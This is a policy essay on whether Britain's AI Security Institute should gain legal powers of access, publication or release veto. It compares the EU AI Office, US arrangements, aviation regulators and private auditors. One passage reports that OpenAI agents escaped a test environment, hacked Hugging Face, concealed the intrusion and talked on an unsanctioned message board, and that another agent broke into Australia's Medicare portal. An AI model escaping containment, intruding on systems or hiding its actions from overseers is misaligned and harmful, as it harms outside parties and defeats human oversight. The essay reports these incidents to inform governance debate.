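People who want to give the UK's AI Security Institute legal powers may have any of four in mind. Parliament could:

- establish the institute by statute, so that ministers could not close it or rewrite its remit by themselves
- let it demand access to models and documents
- give it a right, or a duty, to publish its findings
- let it, or a regulator that it advises, delay or forbid a release

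A law establishing the British institute and requiring it to publish would bind only the British state, whereas powers over access to models and their release would bind companies, most of them American, and would be much harder to enforce. A body can also have one power without the others. South Korea's AI Basic Act, for instance, provides for a safety institute but does not let it demand unreleased models.

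### Who holds which power

The table shows the position in December 2026.

| Body | Exists by statute | Can demand access | Can publish | Can delay or forbid a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK institute | No | No | Yes, within the limits set by ministers and its agreements with companies | No |
| US center | No; the Commerce Department created it | No | Reportedly told to pause in June 2026 | No, though the commerce secretary has used export controls |
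| South Korean institute | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| EU AI Office | The Commission created it, but its powers come from the AI Act | Yes | Yes, subject to confidentiality rules | It cannot require approval in advance, but it can restrict, withdraw or recall a model |

A statute would have made some recent changes to Britain's institute harder. Ministers removed bias from its remit in 2025 with little more than a letter. An act could state the institute's purpose, protect its director from dismissal and make ministers explain any change to Parliament. But a remit written for the models of 2026 might be a poor fit for those of 2029, and amending an act takes much longer than writing a letter. Parliament could avoid most of this problem by defining the purpose broadly.

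Parliament could impose a duty to publish without any company's consent, and it would cost little. For example, it could require the institute to publish a summary of each test within 60 days, unless the director certified that this would endanger national security. A similar rule in the United States would have made it harder for officials to stop the center's public reports. But as long as access is voluntary, a company that disliked the rule could supply fewer models, so the right to publish is more useful to a body that can also demand access.

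### What the European Commission can do

The EU offers the main contrast. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can proceed in steps:

1. It asks the developer for documents and information, stating its legal basis, its purpose and a deadline (European Commission's *Article 91*).
2. If the answers are insufficient, or it wants to investigate a risk on the scale of the whole EU, it evaluates the model. It can appoint independent experts and ask for access through an interface or other technical means, including source code (European Commission's *Article 92*).
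3. It asks the developer to comply with the Act, to reduce a serious risk that the evaluation has revealed, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model (European Commission's *Article 93*).
4. It fines a developer that refuses.

The Act calls these steps "requests", but Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that developers must grant access or face a fine, and that they can also be fined for misleading answers. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage is the higher amount for any company with a turnover above €500 million. A company with a turnover of €30 billion could owe up to €900 million.

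The Commission could get deeper access than any company is known to have given a national institute. According to Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules*, a draft of the procedural rules allowed the Commission to specify access to source code, model weights and the computers that host a model.

Still, the EU does not license models, so a developer can launch one without the Commission's approval. The rules also apply to companies that place a model on the EU market, which European Commission guidance defines as making it available there for the first time. The Commission's position is therefore strongest once a model is on the market. The UK institute has often seen American models earlier than that, but it has no legal powers and therefore no remedy when a company refuses access, whereas European law makes refusal expensive.

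### The case for compulsory testing

The argument for making developers submit their models to a government tester has four premises:

1. A frontier model can harm people who had no say in its release.
2. Some of this harm is preventable only before release.
3. Companies and governments can withdraw voluntary access.
4. A legal duty would secure access.

The incidents of summer 2026 are strong evidence that outsiders can be harmed. *AI safety* (Rough, 2026), a House of Commons Library publication, describes the best-known case, in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment, hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and took steps to conceal it. Chi Onwurah, the chair of the science committee, said in a letter to the AI minister that the agents had communicated through an unsanctioned message board (*AI safety and ARIA governance*, House of Commons, 2026). Another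 OpenAI agent got into Australia's Medicare portal.

However, these agents did their damage during testing, so a mandatory government test shortly before launch would have come too late to stop them. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists weak controls on training, containment and internal use as a separate gap from the lack of access to models. The first premise is true, but it supports supervising the laboratory at least as much as testing models at release.

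#### Whether tests are good enough for a veto

The second premise is most convincing for open-weight models, because nobody can undo their release. The developer of a closed model can still strengthen its filters after launch or switch it off, as Anthropic did when it suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026. But by then a criminal may already have used the model to find a flaw in a power company's network.

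The main objection is that tests may be too unreliable to justify blocking a product. Suppose, for illustration, that five in every 100 new models are too dangerous to release, and that a test catches 80% of them but wrongly flags 10% of the acceptable ones. It would block four dangerous models and nine or ten acceptable ones, and let one dangerous model through. About 70% of the blocked models would be acceptable.

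Supporters of compulsory testing can answer that a successful attack in a test, unlike a failed one, is firm evidence of what a model can do. But the official who decides on the release has to judge whether the model would do serious harm with its safeguards on. For GPT-6.2 Astra, a veto would have depended on predicting how well OpenAI's safeguards would hold against attackers nobody had yet encountered.

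This objection is strong against a permanent ban but much weaker against a short delay. A company loses some revenue and perhaps its lead over a rival if its release is wrongly delayed for two weeks, but it could lose the whole product if the release is wrongly banned. Weak tests can therefore justify a delay that gives the government time to investigate and the company time to fix what the testers find, but they rarely justify a final refusal.

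#### Candour and recruitment

The third premise needs little defence after the White House interrupted the UK institute's access in September 2026. The problem predates that dispute. Rowe reports in *MPs on AI* that in 2024 the Commons science committee wanted the next government to name any company that had refused the institute early access.

Legal powers could make companies less willing to volunteer information. Anthropic and OpenAI have volunteered internal information that helped testers find flaws. A law can require a company to hand over a model by a certain date, but it can't easily require an engineer to mention a weakness that the testers haven't thought of. If every conversation with testers might lead to a fine, the company would probably send lawyers to more of the meetings.

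Legal powers could also put off recruits. Many of the institute's scientists came to do research, but a regulator needs people to prepare evidence for appeals, follow fixed procedures and defend decisions in court. An institute that could stop releases would need both groups, and its scientists might have to schedule their research around the legal work.

These costs depend on how the law works. The AI Act lets the AI Office hold a "structured dialogue" with a company before it requests a measure, so most cases could end in agreement. A British law could keep the voluntary arrangements and let the institute issue a formal demand only after a company refused. If companies cooperate now partly because they expect legislation, this reserve power is more attractive than routine compulsion or a promise never to legislate.

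#### How far British law reaches

The fourth premise is the weakest for Britain. The business committee notes that firms based in the United States and China, outside British jurisdiction, develop most of the leading models. Parliament still has some influence over these firms. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and OpenAI and Anthropic have offices and customers in Britain. The government also buys their products. A law modelled on the EU's could apply to any company that offers a model to British users, wherever it is based.

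Yet such a law would not have covered Mythos 5.1, which was not on sale in Britain. Parliament could write a wider law that covered any developer with a British office, but a company would then face contradictory orders from the British and American governments. Most companies would obey the American government, because it can restrict their exports, cancel their contracts and prosecute their executives, whereas the British government can fine them or exclude them from a smaller market.

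A British law would help more with a developer that found the institute's tests slow or embarrassing but had no instruction from the White House to refuse them. The risk of losing British customers might persuade it to cooperate. The case for compulsory testing is stronger in the United States, where Congress could bind most of the relevant companies directly and no foreign government could easily tell them to disobey.

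### Separating the tester from the regulator

One body can do the testing while another decides on a release, and American aviation shows how two organisations can share the work. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves aircraft designs and can ground planes, while the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents. The NTSB exists by statute, can demand evidence and publishes its findings, but it cannot ground aircraft. It therefore has all of the four powers except the power to stop a product.

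Congress created this separation on purpose. The board began in 1967 inside the Department of Transportation, which also contains the FAA. In 1974 Congress made it fully independent because its investigators might have to criticise the department's own decisions. The department must reply to the board's recommendations within 90 days, but it may reject them.

The Boeing 737 MAX showed the value of keeping accident investigators separate from the regulator. The FAA approved the aircraft in 2017, after delegating much of the checking to Boeing's own employees. Two crashes then killed 346 people, and the FAA grounded the plane in March 2019. That September the NTSB published recommendations about how Boeing and the FAA had assessed pilots' likely reactions to a confusing set of alarms. Investigators who worked for the FAA would have had to criticise their own employer in the middle of a scandal.

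Under this model, an AI institute would test, publish and recommend. A separate regulator would have to accept the recommendation or explain publicly why it had not. The institute's scientists could avoid most of the legal procedure, and a company could appeal against the regulator's decision without attacking the scientists who did the tests.

The comparison is imperfect because the NTSB usually starts work after a crash, when the manufacturer wants to know what went wrong. An AI developer facing a launch date has less reason to be open, since anything it tells the tester might reach the regulator. American law also offers a partial remedy for this. It bars the use of the board's accident reports as evidence in civil lawsuits for damages, which makes it a little safer to speak frankly to investigators. Parliament could similarly protect what developers voluntarily tell the institute. The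 government would also have to find experts for two bodies in a field where it has trouble hiring enough for one. A regulator with weak technical staff would do what the institute told it, so the two bodies would not be separate in practice.

### What British politicians propose

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies" that develop the most powerful models, and the King's Speech that summer repeated the commitment. By October 2026, according to Rough, the government had not introduced such a law. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 gave it powers to make regulations on AI safety, mainly to deal with illegal AI-generated content, but it had not used them.

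Pressure from Parliament grew that autumn. In her letter of 4 September, Onwurah asked the minister whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient after the Hugging Face incident. Ten days later, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) called for a dedicated AI bill and a new regulator. The committee wants the government to ban the most dangerous uses of AI, regulate others according to risk, and impose strong sanctions on organisations that damage people's rights. It also complains that large developers are too free to pass liability on to the businesses that use their models. The committee's chair, Alex Sobel, said in its *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) that no country yet had a fit-for-purpose approach to AI law.

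This was not a call to give the institute a veto. The human rights committee is mostly concerned with discrimination, privacy and redress, for example when software flags a worker for disciplinary action without good reason. The institute no longer studies most of these problems. A regulator designed for them might know little about whether a model could help someone build a weapon, so a single regulator for both would need two rather different kinds of expertise.

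The business committee's report of 18 November comes much closer to the institute's work. Its inquiry had begun in October with evidence from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns. Representatives of four AI companies answered them the same day, and the institute and senior officials followed (the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026)). The committee praises the institute but points out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access, disclosure of incidents, or action when the company and the public testers disagree about safety. Among its ten gaps are:

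- no statutory power of access to models
- no independent verification of companies' safety claims
- no duty to produce evidence of safety before release
- no compulsory reporting of incidents
- no power to restrict or halt deployment

The committee wants the government, which is accountable to Parliament, to make the final decision about acceptable risk. This is consistent with keeping the tester separate from the regulator. The committee also proposes a general duty on developers to prevent harm, new digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse and an international convention, because it thinks none of these would be enough alone. The breadth of the list is a practical weakness, because a complete framework would give every opponent something to object to, while a short bill on access and incident reporting could pass fairly quickly.

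Ministers have chosen a narrower course. On 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that they would cover the reporting of serious incidents and near misses, and ensure that someone can review serious AI incidents properly. Butcher describes them as tighter reporting rules for companies that operate critical national infrastructure. Under such rules the government would learn of more incidents, but the institute would not get a model to test. Carla Baker of the security company Palo Alto Networks told Muncaster that the rules' success would depend on which organisations they covered and how they defined "frontier" and "incident". She also noted that reporting is of little use if nobody is watching the agents, since the Medicare intrusion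 took months to come to light.

On frontier models themselves, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants international principles first, through Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. This is a sensible aim because British jurisdiction is limited. But agreement among the G20 could take years and may end in vague language, and a domestic law on reporting or publication would not obstruct it. The government may also have a less principled reason for the delay. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) describes a government that was struggling to agree how far the rules should go and which risks they should address. In a House of Lords debate in June (Parallel Parliament, 2026), one peer attributed the hesitation to fear of impeding growth. The same peer noted that private companies are developing AI, whereas government laboratories developed early nuclear technology,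 so the state has to regulate a technology it never controlled.

### Government testers or hired auditors

The American government prefers to let companies check themselves. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it calls for four layers of control:

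1. internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use
2. an internal team that checks whether the controls work
3. an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses them
4. an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems

Trump called the accord "morally binding". It creates no legal duties, though it leaves open turning the measures into law later. The signatories disagreed about how much they had achieved. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility".

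In early December the companies agreed to form the internal teams, hire the auditors and announce a plan for technical controls by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim" to hold a board committee meeting by then (The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that none of these dates is a deadline for the auditors to finish.

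An auditor with good access could learn things that a government tester doesn't, because the accord covers training and internal use, where the summer's incidents happened. But each company chooses and pays its own auditor, who reports to the company's board. Financial auditors are in the same position, but the law specifies what a company's accounts must contain and a regulator can punish an auditor for bad work, whereas the accord has no equivalent of either.

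Microsoft, which was not among the six, wants considerably more. Its *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026) proposes compulsory government testing before release for models at "the true frontier". Developers would still evaluate their own models, and qualified outsiders would also assess them, with more outside scrutiny as the risk increased. Governments would test for the most serious risks because they hold the sensitive data and because a frontier-defining model may have abilities that are new to everyone.

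Microsoft wants legislators to go beyond access and create powers in advance, starting with demands for more information, tests and safeguards, and rising if necessary to restrictions on computing power. It also wants graduated limits on AI systems that carry out AI research with little human direction. Gradual measures partly answer the objection that tests are too weak to justify a veto, since a doubtful result could lead to closer monitoring instead of a ban. Microsoft would also like countries to recognise one another's assessments where the methods are equivalent. Developers have worried since 2024 about having to repeat the same test for every government, and mutual recognition could spare them that.

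The company has interests of its own. A rule limited to the best models would spare most of its products, although as a major investor in OpenAI it would bear some of the cost. It also sells cloud computing to customers who may buy more AI if they trust it. Even so, a large developer's support for compulsory testing weakens the claim that the industry could not operate under it. The proposal does not say who decides where the true frontier begins, and a company just below that line would have every reason to dispute it.

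### Building up private assurance

Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that the UK institute could matter even if it never gets legal powers. They want it to support a British industry of private assurance firms, which check AI systems for the organisations that build or buy them. The institute would maintain Inspect, its testing software, as a common standard for new firms. It would also help set requirements for firms that check AI in critical national infrastructure, where the government may want a domestic supplier. The UK Accreditation Service, which certifies testing laboratories and inspectors, could then certify firms that meet these requirements.

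This plan relies on purchasing power instead of compulsion. Even if an American developer refuses to give the institute a model, British hospitals and power companies can refuse to buy systems that no certified firm has checked. The White House accord may also increase demand for certified auditors, since six large companies need auditors by the end of the year, and choosing one with a respected certificate would help them show that they had not hired a lenient one.

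The economic forecasts deserve more caution. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that the surrounding industry already adds more than £1 billion a year to the economy, and cite a government calculation that assurance could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030 with the right support. That would be roughly twentyfold growth within a few years. The government's fund for developing new assurance technology is £11 million.

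Private firms would also depend on clients who could leave after a harsh report, and accreditation would help only if the accreditor was willing to withdraw a firm's certificate. The institute might have to choose between training these firms and doing its own tests, because both would need the same scarce staff. Cavanaugh and Camilleri acknowledge that the role would go beyond the institute's current remit and would need a deliberate political decision. A certified firm checking a hospital's software would usually see the finished product, months after the developer first ran the model in its own laboratory.
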